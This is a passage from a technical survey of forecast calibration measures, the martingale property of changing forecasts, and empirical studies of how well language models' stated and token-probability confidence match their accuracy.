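A method called Learn Then Test exceeded it in 7.8%. It tries thresholds in a fixed order on separate labelled data and stops when the evidence that the error rate is acceptable becomes too weak. Messoudi and Mansar allowed a 10% chance of wrongly certifying a threshold. At that level, certifying that at most 5% of accepted messages are harmful requires at least 45 accepted examples, even if none is harmful.

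### Good answers without calibration, and the reverse

Answers can meet both halves of the requirement even if the forecasts are badly calibrated. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) describes an open yes-or-no model whose software moves every probability between 20% and 80% to 19.9% or 80.1%, whichever is nearer. A probability of 55% becomes 80.1%. The answer at a threshold of 50% is still "yes", but someone with a threshold of 70% would now say "yes" when the answer should be "no".

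Even passing at every threshold doesn't guarantee calibration. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half of the days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. At a threshold of 50%, it rains on 80% of her "yes" days and 20% of her "no" days, so her answers pass. She always says "yes" at thresholds up to 40% and always says "no" at thresholds above 60%. Those answers also pass because it rains on half of all days, but her ECE is 0.20.

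Conversely, calibrated forecasts don't guarantee good answers. Ana, from the first section, always said "no" despite her well-calibrated forecasts of 70%. Ben's forecasts of 90% were badly calibrated, but the "yes" answers he based on them pass at a threshold of 50%. At 80% he would still say "yes", but his answers would fail because it rained on only 70% of the days.

### When miscalibration leads to a worse decision

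Ben's error matters only to people whose threshold lies between 70% and 90%. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, measure the effect of such errors by assigning a loss of τ to a wrong "yes" and 1 − τ to a wrong "no". If claims with a given forecast come true with frequency *q*, the average loss is τ(1 − *q*) for "yes" and (1 − τ)*q* for "no". These differ by |*q* − τ|, so someone with a threshold of 80% who relies on Ben's forecasts loses an extra 0.10 a day on average.

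A forecast leads to the wrong answer only if τ lies between the forecast and the frequency. In that case, |*q* − τ| is at most the distance between them, so the average loss from trusting the forecasts is at most the ECE.

The distance from calibration gives no such protection. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, 75 of 100 claims are true, and the forecaster gives the true ones 74% and the false ones 76%. Changing every forecast to 75% would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, so the distance is only 0.01. But with a threshold of 75% for answering yes, the forecaster answers no to every true claim and yes to every false one.

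### Decision calibration

Several measures judge forecasts directly by the decisions they support. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call forecasts *decision calibrated* for a set of loss functions if users can correctly predict their average losses from the forecasts alone. Formally, let δ be a rule for choosing actions that is best for some loss function in the set. For every loss function ℓ in the set with the same actions, and every such δ,

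E[ℓ(*ŷ*, δ(*f*))] = E[ℓ(*y*, δ(*f*))],

where *y* is the real outcome and *ŷ* is an imaginary outcome drawn with the forecast probability *f*. This guarantees that users know in advance what their decisions will cost on average. It also guarantees that they could not do better by using a rule suited to a different loss function in the set.

Calibration of yes-or-no answers at one threshold requires only that the average forecast equal the frequency of true claims among the "yes" answers, and likewise among the "no" answers. Suppose a forecaster gives half of her claims 60% and the other half 80%, and 70% of each half are true, so her ECE is 0.10. Someone who uses her forecasts with a threshold of 50% says "yes" to everything and is right 70% of the time, as expected. Someone with a threshold of 75% says "yes" only to the second half, and those answers are right 70% of the time rather than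 the expected 80%.

The gaps for "yes" and "no" answers, weighted by how often each answer occurs, add up to at most the ECE, because errors within each group can cancel but not grow. If the condition must hold at every threshold, errors cannot cancel and the condition becomes ordinary calibration.

The approach is most useful when there are many possible outcomes. The number of examples needed to check that a whole list of probabilities is calibrated can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues showed that if users choose among a fixed number of actions, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially. Their method finds the way of dividing forecasts among actions that gives the largest average errors, corrects the forecasts in each group by that group's average error, and repeats. They tried it on a model that distinguishes seven skin conditions, using a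 loss function for treating or not treating a patient. Before the correction, the actual losses were generally much higher than the forecasts implied. Afterwards, the two nearly matched.

They also considered users who can abstain, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, β for "I don't know", and 0 for a right answer. They proved that forecasts are decision calibrated for all such users, whatever their β between 0 and 1, if and only if the probability of the most likely answer is calibrated. A user with β = 0.3, for example, should accept that answer when its probability is at least 70%.

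*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) extends the guarantee to forecasts that are only approximately decision calibrated. If the error is ε, a user could gain at most 2*L*|*A*|ε by replacing some actions with others, where |*A*| is the number of actions and *L* limits how steeply payoffs change with the outcome.

### U-calibration

A forecaster who publishes forecasts doesn't know who will use them. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) therefore consider every possible user whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. A user's regret is how much more the user would have earned if the forecaster had always stated the overall frequency. The *U-calibration error* is the largest regret among these users.

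This error can be high even when the Brier score is good. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of the claims are true, and the forecaster says either 100% or 0% and is right 80% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A user must bet on each claim. A bet on "true" wins 0.9 points if correct and loses 0.1 if wrong, while a bet on "false" wins 0.1 if correct and loses 0.9 if wrong. Over 100 claims, following the forecasts earns 30 points, but always betting on "true" earns 40.

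Kleinberg and colleagues proved that low ECE protects users, whose average regret is at most four times the ECE. They also found a forecasting method that keeps total regret over *T* forecasts to the order of √*T* for any sequence of outcomes, which no method can do for total ECE.

U-calibration is closely related to the requirement on yes-or-no answers. Always saying "yes" would change only a user's "no" answers, and always saying "no" would change only her "yes" answers. Neither change would help her if and only if at least a share τ of the "yes" claims and at most a share τ of the "no" claims are true. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the largest regret of any user is at most twice the largest regret among users who only compare forecasts with a single threshold. A U-calibration error of zero therefore means that the requirement holds at every threshold. Hu and Wu's forecaster,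 who said 40% and 60%, has a U-calibration error of zero.

### Calibration decision loss

Someone who sees that forecaster's numbers can still lose by trusting them. If her threshold is 40%, she says "yes" every day. If she learned that "40%" really meant 20%, she would say "no" on the days with that forecast and gain about 0.17 a day, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. Hu and Wu define the *calibration decision loss* (CDL) as the largest average gain that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could get from replacing each forecast with the observed frequency.

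CDL is closely linked to *swap regret*, which is the most a user could have gained, looking back, by consistently replacing each action with another. She might, for example, replace every "no" with "yes". For one yes-or-no decision, swap regret can be smaller than the gain from correcting the forecasts. The user with a threshold of 40% took the same action every day, and no single replacement would have helped her. But some decisions have a separate action for each forecast, such as how much to stake. Replacing actions then does as much as correcting the forecasts. Hu and Wu proved that CDL equals the largest swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and that

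ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

ECE and CDL differ most when the errors are spread over many forecast values. Suppose a forecaster makes 10,000 forecasts, spread evenly over 100 values, and each value is one percentage point too high. The ECE is 0.01, but the CDL is at most 0.0008, because any given threshold falls between the forecast and the actual frequency for only about one of the 100 values.

This is why a forecaster can reduce CDL faster than ECE. Hu and Wu's method keeps total CDL on the order of √*T* log *T* for any sequence. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (2025) reduces total swap regret to about *T*^(1/3) for the logarithmic score and some important classes of loss, but guarantees only about *T*^(2/3) for other losses.

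Like ECE, CDL is unreliable on a finite sample when every forecast has a different value. Researchers have proposed two solutions:

- Rossellini and colleagues add up the differences between outcome and forecast within a range of forecasts, divide by the total number of forecasts, and take the largest result over all ranges, ignoring its sign. This *cutoff calibration error* is never more than the ECE. Trusting the forecasts costs at most twice this error compared with the best rule that never switches from "yes" to "no" as the forecast rises. They consider this a fair comparison, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.
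- Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, round each forecast at random to a neighbouring point on a grid and then approximate CDL. They choose the spacing of the grid to balance the rounding error against the measured loss. If the resulting error is α, a user who rounds the forecasts in a similar way before acting has a swap regret of at most 4α, whatever the decision.

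### Which measure suits a user who sees only "yes" or "no"?

U-calibration is the best of these measures for such a user. She can't correct probabilities she never sees, so CDL includes losses she can't avoid. Decision calibration would let her know how often a "yes" will be right, but only if someone also gave her the average forecast behind the "yes" answers.

But all three measures assume that the answers follow from the forecasts. Ana and the probability matcher would pass every test, even though someone who relied on Ana's answers would be right 40 percentage points less often than someone who always assumed rain. The user should therefore check the answers directly, by counting how many of the "yes" claims and how many of the "no" claims turn out to be true.

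A user also needs yes-or-no answers based on her own threshold. Suppose a model says "yes" at 50% or above, and its well-calibrated probabilities are 60% for 50 claims and 95% for another 50. It says "yes" to all 100, and about 78% are true. A user who needs 90% can't rely on any of these answers, because she can't tell which half of the claims meet her standard.

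## How often may a forecaster change its mind?

A forecaster who follows one question for weeks gives a series of probabilities for the same event. These probabilities should change as news arrives, but if she updates by conditioning, she can't expect them to move in any particular direction. Observers can therefore criticize a series of forecasts before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

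### Why tomorrow's forecasts should average out to today's

Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives rain on Friday a 50% chance. On Tuesday she will watch a weather bulletin, which is as likely to predict rain as not. If it predicts rain, she will raise her probability to 60%, and otherwise she will lower it to 40%. The average of the two is 50%, her probability on Monday. The same holds for anyone who updates by conditioning. If she will learn exactly one of *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on, the laws of probability require that

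*P*(*H*) = Σ *P*(*E*ᵢ) × *P*(*H* | *E*ᵢ).

Each *P*(*H* | *E*ᵢ) is the credence she will have after learning *E*ᵢ, so the right-hand side is the expected value of tomorrow's credence. If *p*ₜ is her credence on day *t*, then

E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | everything she knows on day *t*] = *p*ₜ.

Mathematicians call such a series a martingale, and this condition the *martingale property*. A rise and a fall need not be equally likely. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If the chance of a gaffe is 1% a day and ten days remain, he has a 90.4% chance of winning. Tomorrow that will almost certainly rise to 91.4%, but the 1% chance that it will fall to zero keeps the average at 90.4%.

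*Beliefs Across Time*, by Denain and Steinhardt, gives a simple example of a violation. Every Monday, a forecaster says there is a 100% chance of rain that Friday, and every Tuesday she says there is a 0% chance. Her Monday forecasts are calibrated only if it rains every Friday, and her Tuesday forecasts only if it never rains on Friday, so they can't both be calibrated. The same is true if she says 80% every Monday and 20% every Tuesday. Because she could predict the drop, she should have given a lower forecast on Monday.

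Denain and Steinhardt conclude that well-calibrated forecasts must have the martingale property, but ordinary calibration isn't enough to guarantee it. Dev, from the first section, was calibrated in the evening and in the morning, yet his evening forecasts of 80% always fell to 70% by morning. The martingale property follows if forecasts are also calibrated among days with the same earlier forecasts. Dev's were not, because it rained on 80% of the days when his forecast fell from 80% to 70%.

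### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar requirement for what people now believe about their own future beliefs. His *reflection principle* is

*P*₁(*A* | *P*₂(*A*) = *x*) = *x*,

where *P*₁ is today's credence and *P*₂ is tomorrow's. On the supposition that you will be 60% sure of rain tomorrow, you should be 60% sure of it today. Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives the version in Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, that your credence should equal your expected future credence.

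The principle fails if you expect to change your mind for bad reasons. In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz imagines you know that a blow to the head tomorrow will make you believe the Earth is flat. Knowing this gives you no reason to believe it now. Van Fraassen (1995) reports that most critics used cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would impair his judgment. A forecaster needs to satisfy the principle only if she expects to change her credences by learning.

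Briggs explains why these cases might also threaten conditioning. Philosophers defend both principles by arguing that anyone who violates them will accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that is sure to lose money. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, give an example for conditioning. Someone is 40% sure that a Mars rover will launch and 30% sure that it will land, so her credence that it will land if it launches is 75%. She therefore pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the rover lands and refunds her if it never launches. The rover launches, and her credence that it will land becomes 50% instead of 75%. She then accepts $50 for promising to pay $100 if it lands. She loses $25 whether or not it lands. A small side bet on the launch makes her lose money even if the rover never launches.

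Betting arguments may still support conditioning but not reflection. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that the betting argument for reflection depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. It concludes that without those assumptions, someone who conditions but violates reflection faces no sure loss, while someone who updates in any other way still does.

### How much movement is too much?

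Augenblick and Rabin measure how much a forecaster changes her mind by adding up the squares of her changes. They measure her uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that, over any period, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For a single day, the difference between the two is

(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)² − [*p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ) − *p*ₜ₊₁(1 − *p*ₜ₊₁)] = (2*p*ₜ − 1)(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁).

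She already knows *p*ₜ, and *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁ has an expected value of zero by the martingale property, so the right-hand side does too. Adding up the days gives the result.

Suppose someone forecasts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, and updates her forecast after each toss. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0%, a squared change of 0.0625. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the squared changes add up to 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected total is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

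A forecaster who starts at 50% therefore has an expected total of at most 0.25, however long she follows the question. If she alternates between 50% and 70%, moving once a day for 20 days, her total is 20 × 0.2² = 0.80, more than three times the limit, and she ends up as uncertain as she began. If she also trades at her own prices, anyone who notices the pattern can sell her a contract that pays $1 if the event happens for 70 cents, buy it back the next day for 50 cents, and make $2 by repeating this over the 20 days.

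A forecaster can make small changes much more often than large ones. Starting from 50%, it can make at most 0.25/0.2² = 6.25 moves of 20 percentage points on average, but up to 2,500 moves of one point. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, points out that spreading those 2,500 moves over ten years would mean four or five a week. A reply describes a forecaster who also starts at 50% but thinks that an AI disaster, if it comes, is equally likely at any time in the next ten years. As long as nothing happens, her probability falls by only about 0.1 points a week on average, and she makes a large move only if the disaster occurs. The expected number of changes therefore depends on how evidence arrives, but the limit on the average sum of squared changes stays the same.

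### A limit on changed answers

The martingale property also limits how often a yes-or-no answer should change, provided the cut-off for switching to "yes" is higher than the cut-off for switching to "no". Suppose a forecaster switches to "yes" when her probability reaches 60%, switches to "no" when it falls to 40%, and otherwise keeps her current answer. She starts at 40%, with the answer "no".

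Suppose a trader can buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if the event happens, at a price equal to her probability. She buys at 40% or below, sells at 60% or above, and repeats this until the outcome is known. Each switch from "no" to "yes" earns her at least 0.2. She loses money only if she still holds a contract when the event fails to happen, and then she loses at most 0.4. The probability that the event doesn't happen is 60%, so her expected loss is at most 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. No trading plan has an expected profit when prices are a martingale, so the expected number of switches from "no" to "yes" is at most 0.24/0.2 = 1.2.

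This is a case of Doob's upcrossing inequality, named after the mathematician Joseph Doob. In the form given in *Martingales in discrete time*, it is

(*b* − *a*) × E[*U*] ≤ E[(*X* − *a*)⁻],

where *U* is the number of rises from *a* or below to *b* or above, *X* is the final value, and (*X* − *a*)⁻ is the amount by which *X* falls short of *a*, or zero if it doesn't.

*Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (Aldous and Shkolnikov, 2012) gives a formula for forecasts that move gradually, without jumps. It implies an average of exactly 1.2 switches to "yes" and 0.8 back to "no". Jumps reduce the number of switches. If the forecaster learned the outcome all at once, she would switch to "yes" only 0.4 times on average.

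Many switches are unlikely. According to Denain and Steinhardt, the probability of at least *n* switches in either direction is at most *r*ⁿ, where *r* is the larger of *a*/*b* and (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). With cut-offs of *a* = 40% and *b* = 60%, *r* is 2/3, so the chance of eight or more switches is at most 4%.

Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, checked a similar result against betting prices for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. If every candidate starts below 20%, the expected number of falls from 20% to 10% across all candidates is 8, and the observed number was 7. Aldous treats the claim that market prices are martingales as a hypothesis, because a price balances buyers against sellers and need not change as one person's conditional probabilities would.

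### Why a single cut-off sets no limit

If the answer changes at 50% in both directions, *b* − *a* is zero and the inequality doesn't limit the number of changes. Augenblick and Rabin describe an election in which a rational forecaster could change her answer at every step. Two politicians take turns speaking, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per turn of making a gaffe that causes the other to win. Whoever is about to speak is slightly less likely to win, so each politician's chance of winning moves back and forth between about 49.975% and 50.025%. More than 90% of the time, there is no gaffe for at least a hundred turns, and the answer to "Who will win?" changes after each one.

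A gap prevents this but makes some answers less accurate. A forecaster who has risen from 40% to 58% still says "no", and is right 42% of the time instead of 58%. The table shows the trade-off for someone who starts at the lower cut-off.

| "No" at or below | "Yes" at or above | Most switches to "yes", on average | Largest loss of accuracy at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | no limit | none |
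| 49% | 51% | 12.5 | 2 points |
| 45% | 55% | 2.5 | 10 points |
| 40% | 60% | 1.2 | 20 points |
| 30% | 70% | 0.5 | 40 points |

With a gap between the cut-offs, a forecaster's answer also depends on her past probabilities. Of two forecasters now at 55%, one who has come down from 70% can still say "yes" while one who has come up from 30% still says "no", even though she thinks the event more likely than not. She could instead answer "I can't say" between the cut-offs, but she could then switch between that and "yes" any number of times if her probability hovered around 60%.

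### What a record of changes can show

A single series rarely has enough movement to show that a forecaster isn't updating rationally. For a series that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. Their simulations suggest that the true 5% cut-off is nearer 1.31. The example's total of 0.80 is below both. Counting crossings gives stronger evidence here, because Denain and Steinhardt's bound puts the probability of 20 crossings between 50% and 70% at no more than 0.12%. That figure is valid only if the observer chose the two levels before seeing the record.

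Some statisticians doubt that a record can refute the martingale property. In *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts* (2020), a post about election forecasts on Andrew Gelman's blog, one commenter argues that the property belongs to a probability model, not to a list of numbers, so anyone who always reports her own model's probabilities satisfies it under that model. Another replies that a forecast that jumps between 1% and 99% every few days may satisfy the property within the model and still show that the model is wrong. Both points are sound. Too much movement can come from a bad model as well as from bad updating, and someone with better information may be able to predict a forecaster's changes even if the forecaster has made no mistake.

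Augenblick and Rabin's main test pools many independent series. As a rule of thumb, they require a total movement of at least 3, which takes about twelve resolved questions that start at 50%. Correlated questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a hundred questions depend on one election, a single surprise shifts the forecasts on all of them, so together they provide little more evidence than one series.

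Random error in the reported probabilities also looks like excess movement. If each report has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 20 daily changes will add about 20 × 2 × 0.05² = 0.10 to the expected total. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction among over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. They think this excess is too large for reasonable reporting errors to explain. In a large sports betting market, they found that movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after they removed very rapid price changes.

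A forecaster can pass the test and still update badly. Someone who ignores all evidence passes because her probability and uncertainty never change. A forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75% also passes, because the factor 2*p*ₜ − 1 is zero at 50%.

### Does rationality bind across time?

Dev's overnight changes might have an innocent cause. Suppose he reads a bulletin every evening and forgets it by morning. Given what he then remembers, 70% is the right forecast, although the overnight change breaks the martingale property.

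Brian Hedden argues in *Time-slice rationality* (2015) that conditioning should be replaced by a rule about which credences your present evidence supports. He would replace reflection with deference to whomever you regard as an expert, which may or may not include your future self. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, identifies two claims in Hedden's view: that all requirements of rationality apply at a single time, and that beliefs about your own attitudes at other times matter only in the way that beliefs about other people's attitudes do. On this view, forecasts would usually obey the martingale property because people usually keep their old evidence and gain more.

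Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, objects that reasoning has rules and takes time. Podgorski (2016) likewise defends norms for mental processes. Hedden has replied that any such norms would derive from more basic requirements that apply at a single time.

David Christensen attacked the betting argument itself in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991). In a case that Easwaran and Stern quote, he thinks rain is 25% likely and his wife thinks it is 50% likely. A bookie makes a bet with each of them at odds that person considers fair, and together they lose $1 whether or not it rains. Christensen sees nothing irrational in a couple disagreeing about rain, so he doubts that a similar loss shows that one person is irrational to have different credences at two times.

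Easwaran and Stern answer that it depends on what the couple are doing. If they are shopping for dinner, and she buys food for a picnic while he buys a roast to eat by the fire, they have wasted money they could have saved by talking. On this account, there is pressure to be coherent whenever people, or one person's earlier and later selves, share an aim and can coordinate. One person's selves usually do both, but someone who converts to a new religion may no longer share the earlier self's aims, and someone who has lost their memory can't coordinate with an earlier self.

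The pressure can be stronger or weaker, and it can come from groups that disagree with each other. Easwaran and Stern describe a woman who is a chemist, a Lutheran and the leader of a political party. If her fellow chemists, Lutherans and party members disagree, she may do better to fit her credences to each group while working with it than to keep the same credences throughout. Her apparent flip-flopping can then be justified, though Easwaran and Stern think she should say, if asked, that she holds some of these views only provisionally.

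Two instances of the same language model in separate conversations resemble the case of memory loss, so if one gives a probability of 70% and the other 40%, neither has changed its mind. A user who acts on both forecasts can still end up with conflicting plans, such as a picnic and a roast. If the software gives the second instance the first one's evidence and forecast, the two can coordinate, and by Easwaran and Stern's standard they should then agree to the extent that they serve the same aim.

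## Do models' stated probabilities match how often they are right?

Language models' stated probabilities usually give some indication of which answers are right, but they often don't match the models' actual accuracy. On hard questions, they tend to be far too high.

Early studies were somewhat encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, found that models can learn to predict whether their own answers are right, and that token probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. According to Grimbly's *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that when models had been trained further on human feedback, the confidence they stated was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

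### Stated numbers and token probabilities

Confidence can be useful by matching how often answers are right, which the expected calibration error (ECE) measures, or by ranking right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

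A model that states its overall accuracy as its probability for every answer has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. A model that states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, even if most of its answers are wrong.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared stated and token-probability confidence in five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models got 16% to 29% of answers right. When they were asked afterwards for the probability that their answers were right, the average they gave was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Token probabilities were better calibrated for all five models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the expected calibration error was 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.63 with stated ones. For Gemma-3-4B, it was 0.50 and 0.78.

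On four easier tests, neither method was consistently better. Normalising the token probabilities differently shifted the ECE by 0.15 on average, so small differences in ECE between studies mean little. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in fewer than 1% of its replies on two of the tests.

Terranova and colleagues also found that stated numbers were the worst calibrated. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, token probabilities did best, followed by the frequency of each answer in repeated samples and then by hedges such as "probably". Tian and colleagues found the opposite, and differences in how developers trained the models may partly explain why. In Terranova and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of verbal confidence. It worsened the calibration of token probabilities and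 repeated samples, though it made them better at ranking answers.

### Larger and newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required precise arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right.

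Larger models had better (lower) Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 with the standard amount and 0.121 with the most.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences aren't all due to better confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Varying its confidence improved that score by 0.04. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, so varying confidence improved the volunteer's score by 0.103, much more than the model's. This result comes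 from one volunteer, so it doesn't show how people in general would do.

A newer model did much worse on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 for 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model also gave its chance of settling each one. The researchers excluded those that were already settled or had faulty wording, which left 87. The stated chances averaged 62%, but the model settled only nine, or 10%.

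Selecting conjectures above 50% doesn't explain the mismatch, since a calibrated forecaster would have settled more than half of them. The researchers didn't fix how much effort each conjecture received, so 10% isn't a precise success rate, but the mismatch is very large. The probabilities were more useful for ranking conjectures. The model settled two of the 42 conjectures it rated in the fifties and three of the eight it rated in the eighties. The AUROC was 0.71, although with only nine successes the approximate 95% interval is 0.52 to 0.91. A mathematician could use the probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many the model would settle.

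### Forecasts of real events

In forecasting tests, models give probabilities for events in the world instead of for their own answers. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On questions settled from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while always stating the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216.

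The Claude models' resolution therefore exceeded their calibration error by only 0.024 to 0.033. For Qwen2.5-7B, the calibration error was larger than the resolution by 0.018. Qwen2.5-32B did better than Qwen2.5-7B, but newer or more expensive Claude models did no better than the others. These results may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because three of the four Claude models have training cut-offs after mid-2025 and their training data may include some of the outcomes.

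*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven model versions for the chances of a home win, a draw and an away win in football matches, and for an overall confidence rating. The models' average probabilities a day before the match broadly matched how often each result occurred, though averaging can hide opposite errors in individual models. The confidence ratings were not calibrated probabilities, but forecasts with higher ratings were right more often. The result a model rated most likely occurred in 73% of the matches where its confidence was highest and in 50% of those where it was lowest.

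Systems that search for news and combine several forecasts do better. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems in July 2026 were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce.

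Accurate forecasts can still be better calibrated. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that adjusting bots' probabilities with a fitted curve improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Correcting forecasts that were all off by about 13 percentage points would improve the score by the same amount.

### Other languages

Confidence is usually less reliable outside English. Grimbly gave seven open models the same 500 multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English but 0.60 in the African languages. Stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probabilities in the African languages, but not in English.

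The models also got fewer questions right in the African languages, and confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well when questions are hard. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the difference in AUROC almost disappeared. When he compared questions whose English versions were equally hard, most of the difference remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. Neither comparison shows whether confidence is less informative in those languages or the questions are just harder for the models.

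Suppose a model answers only the questions it is most confident about and passes the rest to a person. To keep its error rate on African-language questions no higher than in English, it could answer only 7.6% of them. Recalibration doesn't raise this share, because it changes the model's stated probabilities without changing their order.

Speakers of different languages also interpret hedges differently. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to expressions of high certainty than speakers of most of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to expressions of low certainty. A hedge that is well calibrated in English may therefore mislead readers when it is translated.

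### Does verbal confidence track truth or commitment?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether verbal confidence predicts something other than correctness, namely whether the model will stand by its answer. The experiment has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right. It chooses one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or gives a number from 0 to 100.
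3. In another call, it sees the question and answer again and decides whether to commit, so that a fictitious user receives the answer, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

The rating prompt doesn't mention the later decision. Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for each measure of confidence. The first shows how well the measure separates right answers from wrong ones, and the second shows how well it separates answers the model commits to from answers the model withholds. The *decision–truth gap* is the second AUROC minus the first. If confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one 60% of the time, and a committed answer above a withheld one 75% of the time, the gap is 0.15.

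Kumaran tested Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 without written reasoning on MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%, and every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong. The table covers all eight combinations of model and test, but the median and the last column for numbers omit one in which Gemma 4 nearly always output 100.

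| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median decision–truth gap | Combinations with a gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence classes | 0.53–0.65 | 0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Numbers from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Calibrated token probabilities | 0.62–0.80 | 0.018 | 2 of 8 |

Verbal confidence predicted the model's decision considerably better than it predicted correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than verbal confidence did.

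The token probabilities were calibrated only because Kumaran had corrected them using other questions. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the correction lowers 99% to about 75% in a choice between two options. The corrected probabilities had an ECE of 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the uncorrected confidence classes. AUROC is a fairer comparison, because recalibrating verbal confidence without changing how it ranks the answers would not change its AUROC.

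### Would a threshold produce the same gap?

A gap between the AUROC for abstention and the AUROC for correctness doesn't by itself show that verbal confidence measures anything except the chance of being right. A perfectly calibrated model that follows a sensible threshold would also have one. Suppose a model gives half of its answers 60% confidence and the other half 80%, is right at exactly those rates, and abstains when its confidence is below 70%. Its confidence predicts every decision to abstain, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. But some answers at 60% are right and some at 80% are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, which leaves a gap of 0.38.

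Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing from verbal confidence whatever token probabilities can explain. For each model and test, he fits a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from token-probability confidence. The *residual* is the actual rating minus this prediction, so it is positive when the model expresses more confidence than its token probabilities would predict.

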